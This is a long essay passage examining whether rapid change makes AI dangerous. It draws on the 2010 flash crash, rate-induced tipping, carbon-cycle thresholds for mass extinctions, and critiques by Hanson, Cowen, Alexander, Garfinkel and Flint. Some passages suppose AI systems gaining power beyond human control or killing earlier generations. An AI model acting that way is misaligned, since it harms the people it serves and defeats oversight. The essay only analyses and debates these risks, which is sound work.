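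The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, nearly all of the fall came within four and a half minutes. Offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares moved further, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

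Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within milliseconds, made the crash worse but did not cause it. In ordinary conditions these firms buy or sell the last few contracts at the best price just before it moves, at the expense of slower traders. This makes it costlier for other dealers to stay ready to trade, so they may have too little capacity to absorb a large order. On 6 May the high-frequency traders also sold their own holdings at moments when few buyers were left.

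The hazard was a very large order in a nervous market, and speed made it worse. But markets can also crash without modern trading speeds. On 19 October 1987, US shares lost more than a fifth of their value, far more than in the 2010 flash crash, and took much longer to recover. The flash crash did little lasting harm, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources and risk. In the model's terms, growth was extremely fast but the point of no return was far off.

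The official response took weeks. On 10 June, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), approved rules requiring exchanges to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. In September, the SEC (2010) extended the rules to companies in the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds. The official account of the crash, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), appeared on 30 September, nearly five months after the 36-minute event.

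Regulators therefore acted before they had finished diagnosing the problem. The new rules also let people spend weeks deciding what should trigger a pause, so that a computer could apply their decision instantly in the next emergency. Kirilenko and colleagues favour wider use of such pauses, which make traders stop racing one another and offer prices together when the market reopens. Prices turned immediately after the five-second pause, which suggests that it ended the crash, but nobody can observe what would have happened that afternoon without it.

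Advance decisions work well here because a falling price is easy to measure and an exchange can stop its own market. They would be harder to make for a hazard that nobody has seen before or that no single organisation can switch off.

### Systems that fail because conditions change too quickly

In the growth model, a faster harm is more dangerous because it gets larger before anyone stops it. Some systems can also fail because conditions change too quickly, even if the total change is no larger. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. They distinguish it from tipping when conditions cross a threshold at which a stable state disappears, and from tipping caused by random disturbances.

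A ball in a bowl stays near the bottom if someone slides the bowl slowly across a table, but goes over the rim if they jerk the bowl the same distance. In the simplest mathematical model, the stable state moves at a steady rate r and the system returns towards it at a rate k. The system then trails the stable state by a distance r/k, and it tips if this exceeds R, the greatest distance from which it can recover. The critical rate is therefore k × R. A system that takes longer to recover has a smaller k and can tolerate only slower change, just as a longer response time leads to disaster at a lower growth rate.

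Ashwin and colleagues also tested the idea in a very simple climate model that represents the Earth by one average ocean temperature. They changed how strongly the planet's reflection of sunlight depends on temperature, always between the same two settings, and a stable state existed throughout. When the parameter controlling the pace was 0.18 per year, the temperature strayed from its stable value and then returned, but at 0.19 it never came back.

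This is the clearest demonstration that speed can turn a survivable change into a disastrous one, but it is purely mathematical. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the idea might apply in economics and the social sciences, though they don't model a society. Anyone using it as evidence about AI would need to say what a society's stable state is and how far the society can be pushed from that state.

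Two results in the same paper complicate any general rule about speed. Faster change can sometimes prevent tipping, because a system may pass through a dangerous range of conditions before it has time to respond. Methods that look for signs of a system losing stability may also give no warning of rate-induced tipping, because a system can tip this way without losing stability.

Slow change can also be dangerous. *Hydroclimate controls Congo peatland net oxygen release over the past 10,600 years* describes how gradual changes in rainfall and evaporation eventually caused a whole wetland to reorganise abruptly, even though the pace of those changes alone would have given little reason for alarm.

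### Carbon and mass extinctions

The longest record on this question comes from geology. Each of the five great mass extinctions of the past 542 million years accompanied a large change in the Earth's carbon cycle, but many other changes in the cycle did comparatively little damage. In *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system*, Rothman (2017) asked whether speed separates the changes that came with mass extinctions from the others. He took up the palaeontologist Norman Newell's suggestion that extinction happens when evolution fails to keep pace with the environment.

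Rothman collected 31 events in which the mix of carbon isotopes in marine rocks shifted. He recorded the size and duration of each shift, and used a model of the carbon cycle to estimate how much carbon had entered the oceans. He also proposed a natural speed limit for the buildup of carbon. Living things normally lock away some carbon in sediment, and if that burial stopped completely, the oceans would gain carbon at about 23% of the usual rate of supply. A faster change would need an unusual source, such as massive volcanic eruptions.

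Four of the five great extinctions were clearly above this limit. So were four events without a mass extinction, including the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a period of rapid warming about 55 million years ago. In this sample, half of the eight fastest changes accompanied a great extinction, compared with one of the other 23. The association is strong, but it depends on only five extinctions.

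Rothman argues that for changes much faster than the roughly 10,000 years the oceans take to restore their chemistry, the total amount of carbon added matters instead of the rate. He calculated the critical amount as 0.23 × 10,000/(2 × 140,000), or about 0.8% of the carbon in the oceans, where 140,000 is the number of years the normal supply would take to replace all of that carbon. This is about 310 billion tonnes, with an assumed uncertainty of plus or minus 50%. The oceans had absorbed about 155 billion tonnes from human activity since 1850, and the projections he used for 2100 ranged from just below the critical amount to about 74% above it.

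So Rothman's warning about the present is mainly about the total amount of carbon emitted. Emitting the same total more slowly over the next few centuries would not help much, although it would give people more time to reduce the total. He made a similar point to MIT News about a later model of the carbon cycle: "Once we're over the threshold, how we got there may not matter". He expects the consequences of crossing it to develop over about 10,000 years, but does not claim to know what they would be.

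The dating is the weakest part of the study. Rothman acknowledges that he could not do a proper error analysis and that the durations of seven events, including three of the five great extinctions, are poorly known. He found the same trends after removing all seven, but that leaves only two great extinctions in the sample. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* adds that the fossil record understates the highest rates of past warming, which makes thresholds from the distant past hard to apply to change over decades.

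The amount of carbon is also hard to estimate. *Pulses of ocean acidification at the Triassic–Jurassic boundary* notes that the same isotope shift can mean different amounts of carbon, depending on the source. Rothman uses this to explain his exceptions, the four harmless fast events. If their carbon came from methane, his estimates for them would fall by more than half, to below the limit. That may be right, but adjusting only the events that do not fit makes the hypothesis harder to test.

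Other researchers describe the causes differently. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* associates two of the five extinctions with the burial of carbon. One is the end-Ordovician, which Rothman counts among the four fast ones. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* raises the possibility that the state of the climate matters as well as the size of the disturbance. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* suggests that it would take less warming to cause a mass extinction today, because people have already destroyed and divided so many habitats. In the growth model's terms, these other pressures have brought the point of no return closer.

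Ocean chemistry gives the rate hypothesis some independent support. Over long periods, rock weathering and dissolving sediment counteract acid in seawater. *Pulses of ocean acidification at the Triassic–Jurassic boundary* explains that carbon can make seawater seriously corrosive to shells only if it arrives faster than these processes remove its effects. This is a case of a hazard outpacing the response to it, although the response is a chemical process that nobody controls.

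### Whether deliberate steering matters to survival

The oceans' chemistry raises a difficulty for the speed argument, because if systems often correct themselves, people may not need much time to deliberate. AI Impacts therefore reasonably doubts how much deliberate steering matters to survival. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and societies have adapted to new technologies mostly through prices, local customs and trial and error. Deliberate choices have also created some of the worst dangers, such as nuclear weapons.

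Part of the answer is that the argument does not require a central plan. AI Impacts counts noticing problems and adjusting course as part of control, and trial and error works this way. A town that rewrites its building code after a fire is exercising control in this sense, and so is a firm that withdraws a faulty product. Even these small corrections take time, and they fail if the next fire comes before the new code or if the first mistake is fatal.

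The best answer comes from dangers that would not have corrected themselves. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Paul Newman and colleagues later simulated a world without such limits, in which production grew by 3% a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. At that rate, production would grow by about half in the 13 years between the warning and the treaty. If it had doubled every two years, it would have grown about 90-fold.

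Time also mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Many of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike, but they debated for several days before he announced a naval blockade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and one of the advisers, wrote afterwards that a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. He could not know how the alternative would have turned out, but Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons that the advisers did not know about.

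These cases are few, and people chose them because deliberation seemed to work. They make it likely that steering sometimes matters to survival, but the final premise of the speed argument requires that an unsteered future would usually be bad, and they don't show that. The long record of getting by without steering is also weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of history no technology could have destroyed civilisation, so people could learn from almost any mistake.

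## What the over-generalisation objection refutes and what it leaves standing

The over-generalisation objection starts from the fact that the account of how speed worsens a hazard could apply to any technology that spread faster than people could respond to it. Electricity, mobile phones and solar power all grew quickly at some stage, and hardly anyone thinks they threaten humanity. If the speed argument implies that they do, something in it must be wrong or missing.

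### Refutation by parallel argument

Philosophers call this method refutation by logical analogy, or by parallel argument. A critic keeps the structure of an argument, changes its subject, and reaches a conclusion that nobody accepts. Govier (1985) gives an example in *Logical Analogies*. The writer Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them had started with water too, so by the same reasoning water is a dangerous drug.

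The reply shows that Podhoretz's evidence was not enough, but not that marijuana is harmless. The reader still has to work out what was missing. In this case, it is easy to see that he needed to compare addicts with everyone else. Everyone drinks water, so drinking it doesn't help predict who will become an addict. If marijuana use were much more common among people who later took heroin than among people who did not, that would be evidence of some connection, though not necessarily that one drug leads to the other.

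What a parallel can show depends on the type of argument. If an argument is deductively valid, its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. An analogy therefore cannot expose a fault in its reasoning, according to Lander University's notes on logic, and if the conclusion is absurd, at least one premise is false. Many arguments are meant only to make their conclusion more likely, and in these the fault may instead be in the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Govier thinks parallels can discredit such arguments too, partly because of the water example.

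According to *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008), a refutation of this kind is strongest when the parallel argument clearly matches the original, has clearly true premises and has a clearly false conclusion. The match is usually the hardest of these to establish. Govier notes that people have to judge which features of an argument matter before they can say that another argument shares them.

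Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used the method against a different argument for AI risk, in which AI systems pursue goals, most of them bad for people, and become powerful enough to achieve them. Grace rewrote it with corporations in place of AI. Corporations also pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. A few details do not carry over, but she considers them inessential. The problems in the corporate version are real, but people generally do not expect them to end humanity.

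### Electricity, mobile phones and solar power

All three technologies have had periods of rapid growth. The share of American homes with electricity rose from 35% in 1920 to about two thirds in 1930. The International Telecommunication Union counted about 11 million mobile phone subscriptions worldwide in 1990 and 5.3 billion in 2010, a doubling roughly every two and a quarter years. The world's installed solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 1,400 in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years, though solar power still supplies a small share of the world's electricity.

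With mobile phones in place of AI, the speed argument goes as follows. Advances in mobile phones may produce very rapid change in technology and society. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make good choices. Events could move so fast that people have almost no part in them, and a future that people do not help to choose is likely to be bad. Mobile phones may therefore cause an existential catastrophe.

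The premises about people's need for time and about an unsteered future are as plausible for phones as for AI, and phones did bring rapid change. But the premise that events could become too fast for people to take part in them fails for phones. Governments had years to decide where to allow phone masts and whether drivers could text, and each customer could decide when to buy a phone. A defender of the argument can therefore accept its premises about people and control and still reject the conclusion about phones.

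So the parallel refutes the inference that if a technology will bring very rapid change, the change could be too fast for people, but it does not refute the complete argument. Phones, electricity and solar power all show that a technology can bring very rapid change without any risk that the change will be too fast for people. The inference is tempting because AI Impacts offers no separate evidence that events could reach such a pace, and readers who have accepted that AI will bring rapid change may feel that they need no more evidence.

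The objection also depends on what "could" means. If it means any possibility at all, a defender of the argument can reasonably accept that mobile phones could contribute to a catastrophe, but then the argument shows almost nothing about AI. If it means a chance large enough to act on, the conclusion about phones is plainly false, and the defender has to explain why AI is different.

### Three replies and their costs

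One reply is to accept that people should have worried about electricity, phones and solar power as well. This is less strange than it sounds, because a dangerous technology can still turn out well. A single good outcome is weak evidence that the chance of disaster was zero rather than 1%.

A long run of good outcomes is stronger evidence. If 30 fast technologies had each carried an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, people would have had about a 4% chance of getting through all of them. If each had carried a 1% chance, the figure would be about 74%. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence against large risks from speed alone, but weak evidence against small ones. Even this applies only to catastrophes that some people would survive, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity has not died out.

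If we accept the conclusion, AI no longer stands out, so a person who worries about AI only as much as about solar panels has no reason to give it priority. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, argues that much fear of AI is really fear of a fast-changing future in general, and he does not treat that as a reason for special alarm about AI.

Another reply is that the other technologies were not fast enough. This is easy to believe of electricity, which took 38 years to reach 35% of American homes, but less obvious for phones. Suppose a harm from phones had grown in step with the number of subscriptions. A law that took 40 months, as the EU's AI Act did, would have arrived after about one and a half doublings, when the harm was still less than three times its original size. A harm that doubled every four months would have doubled ten times in that period. A harm can therefore be called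 "fast enough" if it doubles many times before people can respond to it.

The defender then has to show that AI will meet this high standard. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they find "already extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks", which regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce. If those limits hold, AI may be no faster in the relevant sense than phones were. The defender also has to fix the standard in advance. Otherwise, whenever somebody points to a fast and harmless technology, the defender can treat its harmlessness as proof that it was not really fast.

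The remaining reply is to add a premise that separates AI from the harmless cases. The premise might concern whether a technology makes decisions itself or whether its failures are reversible. Grace considers this kind of reply to her argument about corporations. People may be able to rein corporations in because corporations consist of people, or corporations may not be intelligent or coherent enough to be an existential threat. She says the original argument would then have to mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

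This seems the most promising reply, but the defender now has to support the new premise with evidence. The premise should also give the right result for technologies that nobody had in mind when choosing it. "AI is not a phone", for example, separates the two cases without explaining why one would be more dangerous. Speed may also add little to the danger. If slow technologies with the new feature are just as dangerous as fast ones, the defender has a good argument for AI risk, but it isn't an argument from speed.

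We also have a reason to distrust premises added to an argument late. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to people choosing which global problems to work on, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. This may be a sign of motivated reasoning. He admitted to some drift himself, having moved from worrying mainly about catastrophic accidents to worrying more about war and political instability. But people can also change their reasons because they have learned something, so drift is a reason to check the new premise but does not refute it.

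### What survives of the three claims about speed

The objection refutes the claim that speed alone makes a technology dangerous, because mobile phones spread quickly and did no great harm. A defender of the claim can avoid this counterexample only by setting the standard of speed too high for any past technology to meet.

The claim that speed is evidence of danger is much harder to weaken with counterexamples. If a group of 100 technologies contains ten dangerous ones, all fast, and 90 harmless ones, 30 of them fast, then speed is three times as common among the dangerous technologies as among the harmless ones. This is a likelihood ratio of 3. Adding electricity, mobile phones and solar power to the fast, harmless technologies lowers the ratio only to about 2.8. Speed would be no evidence of danger in this example only if every harmless technology were also fast, just as drinking water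 is no evidence of heroin use because everyone who doesn't use heroin drinks water too.

Three examples therefore settle very little, especially when a critic has chosen them because they were fast and did no great harm. The claim would be seriously weakened if fast technologies in general were no more likely to be dangerous than slow ones. Finding that out would take a survey of technologies that were not chosen to support a conclusion.

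The objection does not refute the claim that speed worsens dangers that exist for other reasons. Phones are a small example. Text messaging became popular in the United States in the early 2000s, and by the time Washington became the first state to ban texting while driving, in 2007, many drivers already had the habit. But a distracted driver can hit only what is nearby, so the harm could never approach the scale of a civilisation. Solar panels posed even less danger for speed to worsen.

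Listing technologies that had no serious hazard cannot refute a claim about how speed affects hazards. A counterexample would be a severe danger that people would have handled just as well with less time. The failure to solve climate change despite decades of warning shows only that time is not enough. It is not a counterexample, because it is hard to believe that governments would have coped equally well if the same warming had arrived in a tenth of the time.

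### Why the same form of argument does not justify the same worry

People insure their houses against fire but not against meteorites, although the argument for insurance has the same form in both cases. Either event could happen and would be ruinous, and insurance would help, but a fire is more likely. *Analogical Reasoning*, a logic textbook chapter from Pima Open, makes the general point that an inductive argument, one that makes its conclusion probable rather than certain, should be judged more by its content than by its form.

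The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 50% chance that AI will bring very rapid change, and a 20% chance that such change would leave people with almost no part in events. The chance of both is 10%. For mobile phones, the same person might have put the chance of rapid change at 90% but the chance of the next step at only 0.1%. The chance of both is then 0.09%, more than 100 times lower. The remaining premises are about people, so they reduce both figures by the same proportion.

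A person can therefore endorse the speed argument, admit that it applies to phones, and worry far more about AI without contradicting themselves. But almost all of the difference in worry comes from the one-in-five figure, which the speed argument does not justify. That figure has to come from evidence about AI, such as how quickly AI systems will act, how widely people will rely on them, and whether anybody could switch them off.

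### The argument from large impacts

A closely related argument appeals to the size of AI's effects instead of the speed of change. In the short version by Grace and Young, AI will have very large effects on society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Their main counterexample is electricity. Whether the world keeps producing electricity makes an enormous difference, yet nobody regards electricity producers as an existential risk for that reason. They add that AI is a large bundle of technologies, and that almost any large bundle will have large effects.

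AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets out a longer version with a different conclusion. The argument is that AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments, so it is more likely to affect humanity's long-term course. Other things being equal, developments with larger effects are more worth influencing, and people currently seem able to influence AI, so the creation of advanced AI is especially worth trying to influence. A person could accept this conclusion about where effort would do most good while expecting AI to turn out well.

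Several of the replies that AI Impacts lists would be just as relevant to an argument about speed as to one about size. One is that nobody has said what counts as a single development, which could be all of AI or one adjustment to one algorithm. The definition also affects any count of fast technologies, because a narrow product can spread in months while the broad technology behind it takes decades. Another reply is that size is better for dismissing trivial matters than for ranking important ones. It is a reason not to spend half an hour choosing jam, but it doesn't settle whether to work on AI or on better institutions.

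Garfinkel made a deeper criticism in a 2018 talk. He agreed that AI would probably be among the most transformative technologies and that effects on the distant future matter a great deal, but he denied that these points make AI a good thing to work on. He argued that the work must have leverage, meaning that the outcome could go well or badly and would then foreseeably stay that way far into the future. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early on to improve their long-term effects. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well for people today would have had little idea what to do.

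Garfinkel thought the published case for working on AI was incomplete, but he still considered work on AI safety and governance more promising than most alternatives, partly because he estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were doing it with the very long term in mind. When a questioner suggested that AI differs from a steam engine because it solves problems itself, he shared the intuition to some extent. He thought people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But he did not expect that point to come soon, and if the handover took 1,000 years, he doubted that anyone in 2018 could do much about it.

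In that answer, speed strengthens the case for acting. People can prepare now for a handover that takes 20 years, whereas one that takes 1,000 years is mostly a problem for later generations. A reader of the published talk gave another reason to expect people to have more influence over AI than over the wheel. A triangular wheel would never have caught on, but many different kinds of AI might become powerful, so early choices could decide which kind people end up with.

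Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, took the point about speed further in 2019, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces. He guessed that AI will develop more quickly than industry did, that power will therefore be more concentrated during the transition, and that AI's long-term effects will be easier to influence as a result. This is compatible with the speed argument, in which faster change means less control, because the two claims are about different people. A rapid transition might leave a few company executives and officials with more power to shape the future than anyone had in 1780, and everybody else with less.

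Ngo offered this as a personal guess, and it depends on more than speed. Mobile phones spread very quickly without giving a few people control of the future, because many manufacturers and network operators competed to sell them. Concentration is more likely if speed turns a short lead into a large one. Even then, the few people in charge might have enough power to change the future within a week but too little time to work out how to improve it.

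### The argument from past panics

The over-generalisation objection is different from the argument that people have feared every new technology and been wrong, so they are probably wrong about AI. The objection is about whether speed is a good reason for worry, while the argument from past panics is about whether people's worry is a good guide to danger, whatever their reasons. Solar power is a reasonable example for the objection, because capacity grew fast and did little harm, but it doesn't support the argument from past panics, because hardly anyone feared that solar panels would end civilisation. Novels support only the argument from past panics, because eighteenth-century critics warned that they corrupted young readers, but nobody would call the novel a fast technology.

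The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, gave a well-known version of the objection in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic in which people expected it to destroy society. He also conceded that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. So the history of panics is a reason to examine fears about AI carefully, but not to dismiss them without examination.

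The history of technology panics is also a biased sample, because people call a fear a panic after it turns out to be wrong. The public health researchers who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s and the chemists who warned about the ozone layer in 1974 do not appear in collections of foolish predictions. To learn how reliable such fears are, someone would have to list the warnings first and then check how many came true.

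In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a recurring cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into the previous technology, and attention moves to a newer technology before they have good evidence. One of Orben's examples is a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben describes the same cycle repeating since then with television, video games and social media.

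Orben's work is less reassuring than people sometimes think. She does not claim that each fear was baseless, and part of her complaint is that research has been too slow to find out which ones were justified. That delay did limited damage with radio dramas because the stakes were low, but it would matter much more with a technology that could do irreversible harm.

*Rock is Strong* discusses an example from an essay by Scott Alexander, in which a security guard hears noises at night in a shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. The noise keeps turning out to be the wind, so he learns to stop checking. If he hears one noise every night for ten years and a single one is a burglar, his rule is right more than 99.9% of the time, but it fails on the only night when the shop needed a guard. The rule "new technologies turn out fine" could be just as accurate and still be useless for spotting an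 exception. The guard's mistake does not show that any particular noise is a burglar, though, and calling the police every night would also be a mistake.

### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen made a different argument from history. Nobody could foresee the effects of past technologies such as fire, the printing press and fossil fuels, he argued, whether or not people feared them. Printing made the scientific revolution possible but also helped to bring religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. He considers existential catastrophe a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and argues that people who reason their way towards it are creating an illusion of predictability.

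Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what was going to happen.

Alexander then tried three ways of making Cowen's reasoning work. The first was to count catastrophe as one of 100 possible outcomes and so give it a 1% chance, but the outcomes are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. The second was to assume that a danger is zero until someone proves otherwise. He compared this with early statements that there was no evidence of the Covid-19 virus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

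Or perhaps disasters that kill everyone are so rare that people should expect one only if the evidence is strong. This is close to AI Impacts' point about the burden of proof, and Alexander answered it with two base rates. Of about 100 major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, more intelligent species replaced earlier humans about a dozen times and wiped them out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The history is debatable, since some of those species probably interbred or died out for other reasons. Even so, his comparison shows that each side can choose the group of past cases that supports its view.

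Alexander put his own estimate of existential risk from AI at 33%. A weaker part of his reply is his claim that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. If a person knows nothing about three rival statements, and only one can be true, they cannot all have a probability of 50%. The probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is the same fault Alexander found with counting outcomes.

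He was also somewhat unfair to Cowen, whose essay gives reasons for going ahead that do not depend on AI being safe. Cowen believes that a long period of relative calm is ending anyway, so stopping AI would not give people a safe and stable world. He expects great benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks, and would rather the United States led than China. He supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. According to the summary in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also objected that people worried about AI were too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

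This comparison of alternatives is a better argument than the one Alexander attacked. But it relies on forecasts about benefits, China and what would happen without AI, and radical agnosticism should apply to those too. Anyone who can judge that AI is likely to help with other dangers can also try to judge how likely it is to create one.

Alexander's two base rates raise the same difficulty for the over-generalisation objection. Whether the record of fast technologies looks reassuring or alarming depends on whether AI is compared with mobile phones and solar panels or with nuclear weapons. Speed alone cannot show which comparison is right, because all of these technologies advanced quickly in some respect. The choice has to depend on which of them AI resembles in the features that made some technologies capable of catastrophe.

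## Whether all very fast change is dangerous

If every sufficiently fast change were dangerous, it would matter less whether AI is more like mobile phones or nuclear weapons. Some writers accept that all such change is dangerous and treat AI as the most important case. Others think this claim is so sweeping that it discredits the worry about AI.

The undated essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* accepts the claim and argues from only two premises. The first is that AI is likely to bring more change in a short time than has happened since the human species began. The second is that rapid and dramatic change is hard to steer precisely, particularly when the technology is very new and powerful parties want different things. The essay concludes that the result could be extremely bad for people, but it does not estimate how likely this is. The second premise relies on more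 than speed, because an equally fast change would be easier to steer if the technology were familiar and the powerful parties agreed on what they wanted.

### Hanson and the fear of the future

Robin Hanson has argued since at least 2012 that much fear of AI is really fear of change. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned in a book chapter that machines could become far more capable than people without sharing human values. In a reply available online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson replaced the references to machines in one of their passages with "descendants" and argued that the worry was just as reasonable. He wrote that people's capacities have grown at an accelerating rate, and that their values have changed faster when their capacities grew faster. Because lifespans have not become shorter, he argued, each person now lives through more change,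 and older generations have more reason to dislike the powerful young.

Hanson made the case again in 2023. He assumed that human cultures are very malleable, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concluded that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, even if nobody builds advanced AI. At 50 times the present pace, a person who lived to 80 would see as much change as now takes 4,000 years. He argued that people who fear "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what they want, are therefore afraid of something that was likely to happen anyway. He thinks most people have always feared change and would have voted against much of it if they had seen it coming.

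The fiftyfold figure is the least secure of these assumptions. Hanson bases it on theories of growth and on past trends, which include a few great transitions, such as those to farming and industry. But output per person in the United States has grown steadily, with no such acceleration. It is also unclear whether growth could accelerate that much without AI. Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) suggests that an economy dominated by AI might put thousands of years of change into one lifetime. If AI is the most likely cause of the acceleration, a future without AI would be much less strange than he suggests, and fear of AI would be harder to separate from fear of the future.

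In the same essay, Hanson argues that rapid change need not be sudden or violent. Progress was fast during the Industrial Revolution and the computer age, but single inventions rarely changed everything at once. For at least a century, most change has also been peaceful and lawful. He expects many competing organisations to supply AI, with customers and the law restraining them. He takes some fears seriously, including that a fairly sudden shift could leave most people unable to earn a living, and proposes insurance against it. He also thinks it is worth discussing whether societies should stop changing, since people may only have been lucky so far, but he does not think AI is the basic problem in that case.

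Carlsmith separates two claims in Hanson's argument: that AI systems will be more like us than people fear, and that future humans will be less like us. He thinks Hanson has not done enough to support the first. An AI system trained to fit into the human economy need not have human values, and laws that restrain people may not restrain AI systems that hold most of the physical power. On the second, Carlsmith supposes that Hanson is right and human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards. That would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to want more control over it, but it would not make AI any safer.

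Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not manage to fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad after careful reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning has done much to change values. If the Greeks would still be horrified after thinking it through, their example gives us no reason to welcome a future that would horrify us.

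Carlsmith and at least one other critic share some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations value. *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI* describes a hypothetical machine that makes children adopt exactly their parents' values, and argues that parents should not use it because it would take away the children's freedom to change their minds. Critics can therefore want some influence over the future without being what Hanson calls "value totalitarians", who would accept slower growth in return for complete control over values.

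Some readers objected more simply that AI might kill everyone. Young people have often rejected their ancestors' values, but they have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate those ancestors. Hanson replied that this objection assumes human descendants would remain much less likely than AI systems to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed many times faster. He asked how sure anyone could be of that. He also thinks that punishment and social disapproval restrain people more than kindness does, and that they could restrain AI systems too.

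The readers seem to be right that this is a real difference, since a person can regret a world full of strange descendants and still think it far better than a world with no people. But the difference comes from the goals and abilities AI systems might have. Speed explains why humans and AI systems would exist at the same time, but it doesn't explain why one would kill the other.

In his later essay *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson made a form of the over-generalisation objection against a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that how people train an AI system reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson wrote that such arguments "prove way too much", because they apply to any descendants that training or natural selection has changed. Some people had told him that AI differs because it might change faster. He answered that human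 culture would also change quickly, and that he was not sure why clock time should matter, compared with the number of events the creatures experience.

In his own 2012 argument, faster change caused conflict because human lives stayed the same length, so each life contained more change. By the same reasoning, clock time matters to anyone who lives and learns at the ordinary human pace, even if AI systems experience much more in the same year.

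A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* suggested a different answer that does not depend on speed. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will almost certainly stop the engine from working, but a competent engineer can improve the design. People can therefore fear undirected change without fearing all change. Speed matters here only because engineers need time to understand what they are changing.

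### Flint and quick gains in power

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, accepts that rapid gains in power are dangerous in general. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), he tries to use this premise to justify concern about AI while assuming as little as possible about what AI will be like.

Flint starts from the claim that every powerful system people have built so far needs people as working parts. A court cannot serve a summons without staff, and Google's search engine would eventually fail without people to maintain it. People have improved aeroplanes and mobile phones by trial and error, but they cannot tinker with human minds in the same way, so one part of every powerful system has been hard to improve. AI may allow people to build powerful systems without human parts. They could then improve every part, and human power would increase over years or decades. People might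 later lose that power to AI, but Flint expects them to gain it first, if only for minutes.

He then argues that rapid gains in human power have historically raised existential risk, so people should expect this one to do the same. He leaves the risk from AI out of the history to avoid assuming what he wants to prove. He also allows for exceptions. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly acquires great wealth and the ability to remake the world. That would usually go badly, but might go well if the power came slowly enough for the teenager's wisdom to keep up.

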